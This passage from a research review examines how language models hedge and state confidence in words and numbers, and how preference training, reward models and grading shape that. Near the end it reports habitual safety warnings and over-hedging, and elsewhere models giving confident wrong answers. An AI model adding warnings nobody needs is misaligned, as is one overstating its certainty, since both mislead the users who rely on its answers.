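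The six hedges in the earlier table keep a fairly steady order, so the instability behind Qwen3-32B's low figure probably comes mainly from its other hedges. The evidence best fits a two-way split whose order is consistent but whose gap is often small, with a few weak bands inside the hedged part. That is coarser than the models' vocabulary and slightly finer than Tversky's three settings.

### What the averages could hide

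The instruction to hedge may have narrowed the gap in average confidence between ordinary hedges and unhedged sentences. Liu and Cohan's prompt asked for a hedged answer whether or not the model was in doubt. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, even though its intrinsic confidence was 100%. Such cases raise the averages for ordinary hedges. A model free to choose might hedge more selectively, although the results of Yona and colleagues suggest that it might not hedge at all.

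Averages also hide how much confidence varies among sentences with the same hedge. On PopQA, the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's confidence under each hedge is about as large as the gap between the averages for "probably" and "possibly". If confidence under each word roughly follows a bell curve, a random "probably" sentence has higher confidence than a random "possibly" sentence about 75% of the time, and higher than a random "likely" sentence about 55% of the time. A listener therefore learns a little from hearing "probably" rather than "possibly", but almost nothing from hearing it rather than "likely". Some of this overlap is measurement error, because an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of about 11 points when the true figure is 60%. The model's real confidence probably differs between hedges a little more clearly than these percentages suggest.

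The limit of one hedge per sentence matters less than the limit on answer length. When Liu and Cohan removed the hedge limit for three models, the average number of hedges per sentence was mostly between 1.0 and 1.4. Models had to reply in a few sentences, with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not apply to long answers in which doubt builds up over several paragraphs.

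Liu and Cohan tried a prompt like those in MetaFaith on four models, and the hedges moved closer together in all of them. The coefficient of variation fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama3.1-8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Yet such prompts raise faithfulness scores. Both results would make sense if the prompts mainly shift a model's wording towards the middle of the scale, which would improve the match with confidence on average without adding any levels.

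### What hedges are worth as predictions

Agreement between samples has a further weakness as a measure of confidence: a model that makes the same mistake 20 times counts as certain. Duan and colleagues avoid this because they fit the value of each hedge to whether the answers are right. Their method, VOCAL, gives an answer with several hedges the average of their values, and looks for the values with the best log score. If a hedge with value c appears alone in n answers, of which k are right, the quantity to minimise is

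−k ln c − (n − k) ln(1 − c),

and the best value of c is k/n, the share of right answers. VOCAL also pulls hedges with similar wording towards each other, to steady the values of rare ones. This is a crude guide to meaning, since "likely" and "unlikely" are similar in wording too.

The training sets had only 300 questions per dataset, and the values for individual hedges are erratic. For GPT-3.5, "not completely confident" had a value of 0.003 on medical questions and 0.76 on science questions. For GPT-4o on science questions, eight of 23 phrases had the same value, 0.355, including "because", "can" and "very likely". The low value for "very likely" is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o uses that phrase for doubtful answers.

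Taken together, a model's hedges modestly predict whether its answers are right. Duan and colleagues used the learned values to separate right from wrong answers on new questions, and in six comparisons with other methods the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's hedges gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing, when read with their usual human meanings, and about 0.6 with the learned values. Values learned from one model also worked on others, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on SciQ, so models seem to hedge in somewhat similar ways. Two or three levels of confidence would be enough to produce AUROCs of this size.

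Duan and colleagues also found that larger models use more varied hedges, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 using a wider range of phrases than Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt supplied a list of phrases to include, so the result shows only how widely models choose from a given list. Using more phrases also doesn't prove that a model expresses finer gradations of confidence. In Liu and Cohan's data, more accurate models tended to have hedges closer together, with a correlation of −0.61 between accuracy and the coefficient of variation.

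### Words for future events

All these measurements concern questions that already have answers. No study seems to have examined the words models use for their own forecasts.

The closest work is *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), which tested nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4. Each model was given 100 estimates of the probability of an event such as a flood, a cancer or a severe drug reaction, presented as the output of an imaginary forecasting program. The model had to describe the likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and choose another phrase for how certain the forecast was. The models usually gave the same phrase for the same input, but were worse at matching stronger phrases to higher numbers, especially when describing the certainty of the forecast. Replacing the 100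 estimates with summary figures did not solve the problem.

The study's calibration score penalises a model both for putting phrases in the wrong order and for never using some of them, so you can't tell from a low score how many of the seven levels the model distinguished. The prompt also gave the probability, so the models were translating a number into a word, as in the tests by Petridis and colleagues, rather than making their own forecasts.

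Tversky's claim in its original form is still untested for the words models use, and sample agreement can't test it. Researchers would have to collect forecasts in words, wait for the outcomes, and compare how often the events called "possible", "likely" and "very likely" happened.

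## How models use a numerical confidence scale

A model that reports its confidence as a number could make finer distinctions than it can with words. In practice, most models use only a small part of the scale from 0 to 100 and give the same few values repeatedly.

### A few favourite numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models questions from MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). Each model used only 15 to 28 distinct numbers, and its three most common ones covered 78% to 92% of its answers.

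| Model | Distinct numbers | Commonest number (share of answers) | Share of top three | Accuracy at commonest number | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28 | 90 (36%) | 78% | 79% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24 | 90 (39%) | 82% | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 95 (51%) | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 100 (68%) | 92% | 79% | 78% |
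| Qwen3-30B | 15 | 100 (56%) | 90% | 71% | 68% |

The last two columns are nearly the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, one percentage point above its overall accuracy. A model's most common number therefore works as a default, and readers can learn very little from it about a particular answer.

These figures conflict with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report. If Gemini was hardly more accurate when it gave a confidence of 100 than when it gave a lower number, well over half of its wrong answers must also have received 100. Its AUROC would then be only about 0.6, even if it ranked its other answers perfectly. The finding that confidence scores cluster on a few numbers is more trustworthy, because other researchers have found it too.

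### Why a 0–20 scale spread the answers

When GPT-5.2 rated its MMLU answers from 0 to 100, 94% of its ratings were multiples of five. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to 0–20, only 61% were.

The shorter scale, from 0 to 20, has 21 levels that correspond exactly to the multiples of five from 0 to 100, so 85, 90 and 95 become 17, 18 and 19. Because these are not round numbers, a preference for round numbers no longer favours some of them over their neighbours.

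Entropy measures how evenly answers spread over the available values. Using two values equally often gives an entropy of 1 bit, and each further bit doubles the number of equally common values. On the 0–20 scale, GPT-5.2's ratings had an entropy of 2.85 bits, equivalent to about seven equally common values. Dai and Wang give 1.48 bits for the 0–100 scale, but the shares of ratings they report imply between 1.9 and 2.6 bits, or about four to six equally common values. The shorter scale spread the ratings more, but the gain was smaller than the published figures suggest.

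A wider spread of ratings is useful only if the extra differences relate to whether answers are correct. To test this, Dai and Wang used the M-ratio, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it could, given the model's performance on the task. A value of 1 means the ratings use all the available information. With a seventh model included, the average M-ratio was 0.70 on a 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. Every model did better on 0–20 than on 0–100, and for two models the gain was the same at three sampling temperatures, which control the randomness of a model's word choice.

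However, the M-ratio is a sensitive measure. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) compared two copies of one model stored at different numerical precision. Ranking four subject areas by M-ratio gave unrelated orders for the two copies, but ranking them by AUROC gave the same order. Dai and Wang's calculation also divides ratings into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale. The 0–10 scale has only one rating above the 90% line, the 0–20 scale has two and the 0–100 scale has ten, so changing the scale also changes which ratings count as high. Some of the advantage of the 0–20 scale may come from where its points fall relative to the cutoff.

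### Scales without familiar numbers

Other scales tested whether models adjust to new endpoints. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, the models' ratings crowded even closer to the top, though taking the instruction literally would have spread them over the whole range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered 3% of the range, or little more than one point, and the M-ratio fell for every model. Models seem to use a rating of 95 partly as a habitual way of saying "confident", regardless of what the bottom of the scale means.

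The scale from 3 to 38 removed most of the familiar numbers. Only seven of its 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, so a model without a preference would choose one about 19% of the time. The six models chose one on 58% to 68% of questions. They also gave ratings clearly outside the range 9% to 21% of the time. Even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 slightly reduced both the M-ratio and the share of round numbers, which suggests that models favour 100 itself.

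Dai and Wang suggest that models prefer round numbers because such numbers are common in training text. As support, they show that two open models put most of their probability on multiples of five just before writing a rating. But a model's output follows from these probabilities, so this mostly restates the finding without identifying its cause. Models also round percentages that don't express confidence. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, when models worked without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages they assigned to investments were multiples of five. The American survey data showed that people round their probabilities in much the same way.

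### Whether a shorter scale helps elsewhere

Small models can be much more extreme. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions, after publicly registering his hypotheses and analysis plan. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95% or more in 92% of readable replies, and six of the seven did so in more than 87%. They answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

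Cacioli classified all seven models' ratings as invalid. His screen splits the scale at 50 and rejects a model if more than 95% of its ratings fall on one side, so it would also reject a model that made fine, accurate distinctions between 60 and 100. The seven models' ratings still contained a little information, since their AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68 and the models' average confidence was lower on harder questions.

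He also tried ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but five of the models then answered less than 5% of the questions correctly. Many models may have named a class without answering the question, because the prompt asked them to classify their confidence in "the answer above" before they had given one. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether ten levels are better than 101.

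In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify film reviews, questions and shopping searches. On 872 film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight values on the 0–100 confidence scale, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. Across all four datasets, its five most common values covered 92% of its ratings. On a 0–9 scale, the top five covered 99%, partly because five values make up half of that scale.

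The more concentrated ratings were just as useful for setting doubtful cases aside. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured this with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which averages a classifier's accuracy as it rejects increasing shares of its least confident answers. The score went from 0.713 to 0.716 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.771 to 0.773 for Claude.

This conflicts with Dai and Wang's results less than it seems to. Dai and Wang also found the 0–10 scale about as good as 0–100. Only their 0–20 scale was clearly better, and Merdjanovska and colleagues did not test it. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found 0–100 better calibrated than 0–1 when models graded other models' answers, so a shorter scale is not reliably better. Only one study, using a fragile measure, supports the 0–20 scale, whereas all three studies that counted ratings found that models concentrate them on a few values.

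### What too few levels cost

A hospital or website that wants a model to handle only high-confidence cases can set a threshold, accept the model's answers above it, and leave the rest to people. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) examined how finely such a threshold can be set, using nine models and three sets of yes-or-no questions. In the typical combination of model and test, the stated confidence had only six levels, and 58% of the cases shared a single level.

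Suppose that a model assigns 98% confidence to 20% of its answers, 95% to another 58%, and lower numbers to the rest. A threshold of 98% accepts 20% of the answers, and a threshold of 95% accepts 78%. No threshold selects exactly the surest 70%, because the answers at 95% are all tied. If those answers turn out to be right 83% of the time, recalibration can change every 95% to 83%, but the answers remain tied.

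The film reviews show the drawback in practice. An operator using Qwen3-32B's ratings could set aside 23.6% of the reviews and reach 97.9% accuracy on the rest. If the target were 98%, the operator would have to move to the next available threshold, which sets aside 39.7%.

A scale with few levels can also mislead researchers who compare methods. Many draw a straight line between the results at two neighbouring thresholds and credit a method with the performance along that line, although no threshold on the scale produces it. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that measuring agreement among repeated answers ranked first of five methods under this practice, but last when they counted only thresholds that exist.

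Sun and colleagues found that models ranked cases less well when they had to give their confidence to three decimals. The extra digits were mostly noise, and the ranking deteriorated in all six combinations they tried, severely in some.

### Finer sources of confidence

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. Merdjanovska and colleagues used these probabilities to recover distinctions that the written number hides. Their formula is

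confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit),

where each average weights the digits by their probabilities. Suppose that a model writes 95, but its probabilities for the first digit were 80% for 9 and 20% for 8, and for the second 90% for 5 and 10% for 0. The averages are 8.8 and 4.5, so the confidence is 92.5. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.

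With this method, Qwen3-32B's ratings had at least 630 distinct values on every dataset, up from at most 12. An operator could reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews by setting aside 28.1% of them instead of 39.7%. The method needs no extra text, but it requires token probabilities, which many developers don't provide. They were available for only two of the nine models that Sun and colleagues tested.

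Repeated sampling works without this access but takes more compute. Agreement among n answers can take at most n values, so four samples give at most four levels. Averaging the confidence the model states in each sample gives more levels. The table compares the methods for Qwen3-32B, with compute relative to asking for the answer alone.

| Source of confidence | Share of five commonest values | AUROC | Cost |
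|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 92% | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| Stated number weighted by token probabilities | 1% | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| Average of four stated numbers | 45% | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| Agreement among four answers | 100% | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0% | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Two best guesses, each with a stated number | 93% | 0.69 | 2.3 |

Finer values did not improve discrimination much. Weighting by token probabilities raised the AUROC by only 0.01, and the method with the highest AUROC produced ratings as concentrated as the plain ones. The written number therefore does hide distinctions, as in the second version of collapse, but most of them are little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

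Sun and colleagues found the same with a method that takes more computation. They asked each model ten simpler questions about a case and trained a small statistical model to combine the replies into one score. The median number of confidence levels rose from 6 to 228, but the ranking improved in only 4 of 25 combinations. Asking ten paraphrases of the original question improved it in 9 of the 25. Weaker models gained most, and for some of the stronger ones the combined score was worse than a single stated number.

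### Why the answers crowd near the top

Tversky's three settings, "no", "maybe" and "yes", cover the whole scale. The ratings in these studies cluster between about 90 and 100, so they look more like two or three ways of saying "yes" than like those three settings.

The "no" is missing partly because of the questions researchers asked. A model normally gives the answer it finds most probable, so on a yes-or-no question its confidence in that answer should never be below 50%. In the data of Sun and colleagues, it was at least 50% in more than 97% of cases. On an open question, though, the most probable answer can easily have only a 20% chance of being right. Yet Cacioli's small models almost never gave a number under 50, even though they got at least a quarter of their trivia questions wrong.

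Easy questions also explain some of the high ratings, since a model that is right 80% of the time should often report high confidence. But if that model were calibrated, its ratings would also average 80%. On Dai and Wang's questions, the models' overall accuracy was between 68% and 81%, while the ratings they gave most often were between 90 and 100, which is higher than the ease of the questions can explain.

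On much harder tasks, the cluster moves down. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give its chance of success on each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model had put 42 of these between 50% and 59% and nine at 80% or above, including one at 90%. The design excluded anything under 50%, so the model might have used the lower half of the scale if allowed.

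It was still far too confident, settling only nine of the problems when its estimates implied about 54. But it settled a larger share of the problems it was more confident about: 3 of the 61 it had put below 70%, 3 of the 17 in the seventies and 3 of the 8 in the eighties. A preference for 95 is therefore not fixed, at least in this model, and the levels below it can carry information.

### Numbers for future events

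Forecasts are closer to what Tversky described, and a model can use the whole scale for them, because it can give an event a 5% chance without contradicting itself. Many forecasting studies report only overall scores, which don't show how a model spreads its numbers across the scale. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, describe the forecasts of four Claude models on Polymarket questions as "hedged". The models' Brier scores for recent events were between 0.183 and 0.192, while giving every event the average rate would have scored about 0.216. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the calibration errors of five models were only 4 to 7 points, but these models had seen the current market prices and could have followed them.

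*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 events from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Each model answered yes or no and then gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number of 90 or more in 104 of its 300 forecasts and a number under 50 in only one, which, taken literally, means that nearly every event was likely to happen.

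GPT-5.2 had evidently reported confidence in its own answer instead of the chance of "yes". Only 40% of the events happened, but its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time, so many of them must have been "no". Nel's finding of a 40-point calibration error for this model is therefore misleading. When it gave a confidence above 90, its answer was right about 72% of the time, which is the same kind of overconfidence as in the ratings on quiz questions.

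Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, and its forecasts are very different from the quiz ratings. They cover the whole scale, with 16 to 42 forecasts in each tenth. We can't tell from these counts how many different numbers the model used, but it clearly made finer distinctions than "no", "maybe" and "yes".

What happened afterwards was less finely graded. Nel's table labels one column as accuracy, but its figures match the share of events that happened, since together they give the 40% for the whole set. Read that way, they fall into three groups:

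| Claude Opus 4.5's forecast | Number of events | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 68 | 19% |
| 20% to 59% | 143 | 34% |
| 60% and above | 89 | 66% |

Within the middle group, the share hardly changed, from 33% for forecasts in the twenties to 35% for those in the fifties. A calibrated forecaster's share would have risen by about 30 points. Three groups fit these results well, but the groups were chosen after looking at the outcomes, and each tenth of the scale contains only about 30 events, so a larger set might reveal finer differences. Developers of forecasting systems try to get models to make finer distinctions. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) includes an instruction to "distinguish 0.6 from 0.7", which takes hundreds of forecasts at each level to verify.

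## What preference training does to hedging

Many researchers blame preference training, and RLHF in particular, for how seldom models hedge. It might sharpen the model's internal probabilities, leaving fewer real differences in confidence to report, or it might change only the wording. The evidence is hard to interpret because developers rarely release versions of a model from both just before and just after preference training. Most comparisons therefore cover all of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

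### Before and after post-training

The classic evidence is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely in the pretrained model and much less closely after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy. But according to Ulmer and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made models' token probabilities less well calibrated and the confidence they state as a number better calibrated.

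Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) found much the same split in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, which compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. The instruction-tuned versions had worse-calibrated token probabilities in all nine comparisons, but better-calibrated stated confidence in six.

On school science questions, the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence fell from 33 points to 8.5, but this doesn't show that the model learned finer distinctions. Its accuracy was 82% before and after post-training, so nearly all of the gain came from raising its average stated confidence from 49% to 90%. The tuned model's average stayed between 90% and 92% on all three tests, although its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. The base model's average was just as flat, at 47% to 49%. Post-training seems to have replaced one default level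 with another, although averages can hide variation between questions. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence also rose, but the model remained underconfident. On common-sense questions, the tuned version's stated confidence averaged 39%, while its accuracy was 82.5%.

These tuned models had gone through several training stages. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the stages separately using Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each one. Its preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They asked every checkpoint 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

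| Checkpoint | Right, at 95% or more | Wrong, at 95% or more | Share of these answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors increased at every stage. Before preference training began, instruction tuning had doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong, so preference training can't be the only cause.

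The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives three different counts of confident errors for the base Llama-3.1-8B (23, 38 and 63). Its tables are also inconsistent about whether post-training made models more or less accurate.

The chat format also affects how often tuned models make confident errors. Huang and colleagues ran three tuned models with and without the markup that sets out a conversation. Without it, about half of the increase in confident errors disappeared for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. They concluded that changed weights explain most of the increase, but their counts suggest a larger role for the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related effect, with tuned models more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

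### Words of doubt in answers and in preference data

A model whose token probabilities have sharpened could still hedge well in words, so hedging needs to be studied separately. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine chat models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions, each with 49 different prompts. Under the standard prompt, only 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. Under the other prompts, which asked for a certainty level, step-by-step reasoning or both, 20% of answers contained words of certainty and 14% contained words of doubt. Answers with words of certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers with words of doubt were right 32% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

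To find where the imbalance came from, Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models: a base model, an instruction-tuned one and one with RLHF. The first two used more words of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF model used more words of certainty. The LLaMA-2 base and chat models differed in the same way. The GPT-3 comparison is the strongest evidence that RLHF specifically caused the imbalance, because it includes a checkpoint between instruction tuning and RLHF, but it covers only one family of old models.

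Current models don't seem to overuse words of certainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., November 2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and found emphatic wording such as "definitely" in only 2.1% of wrong answers. The study didn't ask the models how certain they were, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was weak evidence that an answer was wrong (AUROC 0.56). The study counted the other 75.3% of wrong answers as unhedged, but that figure is probably too high because the coding scheme grouped "likely" with plain statements. The system prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedges.

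Zhou and colleagues then looked for the bias in four datasets used to train a reward model, each made up of pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected. Words of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Words of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators therefore preferred texts that expressed neither doubt nor certainty.

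This bias is small. By these percentages, annotators chose a hedged text about 47% of the time, instead of 50%. The bias may not reflect a dislike of hedges. The same paper found that hedged answers are wrong more often, so annotators who cared only about correctness would also have rejected them more often.

### How reward models score a hedge

Zhou and colleagues removed this ambiguity by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the wording. They tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, using questions about capital cities and 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The order matches the annotators' choices, but the gaps look far larger than one would expect from a 47% to 53% split. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak pattern in its training data.

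A similar pattern appears with numerical confidence scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) appended different scores to the same answers and compared the rewards from two models, one of them a DPO-trained chat model used as an implicit reward model. Answers with higher scores received higher rewards, whether annotators had chosen or rejected the answer.

The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the one that led a standard leaderboard, on questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Accuracy was how often a reward model scored the correct answer above a wrong one. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of only the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

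A reward model should score a direct answer above a hedged one when the answer is right, and below it when the answer is wrong. On mathematics questions, the four newer reward models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher at most 6% of the time. On a general-knowledge set, one of them did so 63% of the time, so the bias toward direct answers is not inevitable.

Fein and colleagues also found a cheap way to reduce it. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over a few hundred or more hedged answers, did the same for the direct versions, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction p that stands for hedging. Before the reward model scores a new answer with activation vector h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

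h − (p · h)p.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to a hedge (points) | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

Average accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models stayed at 70.1%. The DeBERTa model is the one Zhou and colleagues tested. It was close to chance on these questions and had little accuracy to lose, so its smaller drop doesn't show that the bias has grown since.

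A similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence was less reliable. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the reward model's preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. In the Llama model, the direction evidently contained useful information as well as bias.

A biased reward model does not necessarily produce a biased chat model. In the most direct test of this step, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with RLHF, using Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model. Although the reward model penalized hedges by 27 points, the chat model's stated confidence did not change. It rose only when they added a penalty on long answers, which also lowered accuracy on trivia questions. They concluded that removing one bias had redirected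 the training towards another.

This result weakens the simple case against RLHF but doesn't refute it. The starting model had already gone through post-training, so an earlier stage may have caused the damage. Stated confidence also differs from how often a model hedges, and the reward model penalises hedging directly.

### How a uniform penalty removes mild hedges

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the size of the penalty. If every hedge lowers the reward by the same amount c, this solution multiplies the odds of giving an answer with a hedge rather than without one by e^(-c/β), whatever the question.

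1. Take one answer in two versions, plain and hedged. The hedged version scores lower by Δ.
2. Training divides the odds of the hedged version by e^(Δ/β). With Δ = 3 and β = 1, it divides them by about 20.
3. The divisor is the same however unsure the model is. Where the model used to hedge almost always, it still hedges fairly often, but where it hedged only sometimes, it nearly stops.

The table applies the divisor of 20 to a made-up model that hedged more as its confidence fell.

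| Intrinsic confidence | Answers hedged before | Answers hedged after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 49% |
| 60% | 70% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% | 3% |
| 95% | 10% | under 1% |

Before training, the model hedged at a different rate at each of the four confidence levels. Afterwards, it nearly always states answers at 60%, 80% and 95% as plain assertions, and most of the remaining hedges express extreme doubt. Because of the penalty, the model now expresses moderate doubt the same way as near-certainty, though its intrinsic confidence has not changed.

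The older chat models fit this pattern, since their hedged answers were barely better than guesses. The newer ones fit it less well. In Sadi and colleagues' data, 36% of hedged answers were right, compared with 60% of unhedged ones, a smaller difference than we would expect if models hedged only when in extreme doubt.

The effect of preference training on the mix of hedges depends on whether every hedge carries the same penalty. If "probably" lowered the reward by one point and "I really don't know" lowered it by three, training would divide the odds of the first by about 2.7 and the odds of the second by about 20, so mild hedges would survive better than strong ones. Fein and colleagues tested a single hedge, and Zhou and colleagues published only an average for the whole group, so their scores don't show whether the penalty is uniform.

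DPO also keeps pushing to widen the gap between better and worse answers, as Huang and colleagues derive from its loss function. The loss for a pair of answers is −ln σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function and m measures how far training has widened the gap between them. The slope of this loss approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it. When they trained Mistral-7B repeatedly on the same preference data, its confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth. A cap on m, tighter where the starting model was unsure, kept the number at 1,559. The cap made almost no difference after a single pass, so the problem mainly affects prolonged training.

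Dropping a mild hedge matters because people take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game with an AI agent. For each of 106 questions, players saw only the opening of the agent's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on it about 90% of the time when it used words of certainty, about as often when it made a plain statement, and about 10% of the time when it used words of doubt. Players differed on whether to rely on expressions between certainty and doubt.

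In a second version, new players saw complete answers, got feedback over 50 rounds, and gained or lost a point each time they relied on Marvin. When he used words of certainty for right answers and words of doubt for wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with words of certainty during the first 20 rounds. These players chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, although his wording was reliable again by then. A group that instead saw five right answers with words of doubt recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

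### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Ordinary grading adds to the pressure from preference training because it rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns 0, so a model that maximises its score should guess even when p is 1%. They prove that, however uncertain the model is about which grader of this kind will mark it, some answer has a higher expected score than every form of abstention.

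The argument explains confident guesses better than it explains missing hedges. "Probably Lima" normally gets the same mark as "Lima", so a developer who selects models by these scores has no reason to notice when hedges disappear. Reinforcement learning with the same all-or-nothing marks appears to have similar effects. It raised the number of confident errors in Tülu 3 from 621 to 852, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewards for correctness alone tended to make models more overconfident than rewards that also score confidence.

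Sadi and colleagues removed the key information from 142 questions to test how five models respond when they can only guess. One question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 34% of cases, and 52% of the answers they did give were wrong. Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. Hedges appeared in 27% of the wrong answers, compared with 22% of wrong answers to the complete questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kalai and colleagues would predict this, but a reward model that penalises doubt would lead to the same behaviour.

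### Caveats added to everything

The opposite failure is a model that hedges every answer, whatever its confidence, which would be as uninformative as never hedging. Prompts can produce this failure. When Huang and colleagues instructed Llama-3-8B to express uncertainty, its confident errors fell only from 324 to 306, but it kept just 65% of its correct answers. They call this severe over-hedging. Ulmer and colleagues saw a similar effect from prompts with strict social hierarchies.

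There is much less evidence that preference training itself has this effect. Sadi and colleagues found that models gave people who claimed to be experts as many safety warnings as anyone else, which suggests that they warn out of habit and don't adapt to the reader. But a safety warning, such as one about mixing cleaning products, doesn't show how confident the model is in its answer.

The risk may grow if developers try to correct the bias against hedges. After Fein and colleagues corrected for it, the four newer reward models still preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly, but by much less. They scored the hedged version higher in 23% to 45% of these cases, depending on the model and the test. A chat model trained on such rewards might hedge many answers it had good reason to state plainly, though this is a guess because Fein and colleagues didn't train one.

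### Stock phrases in the training data

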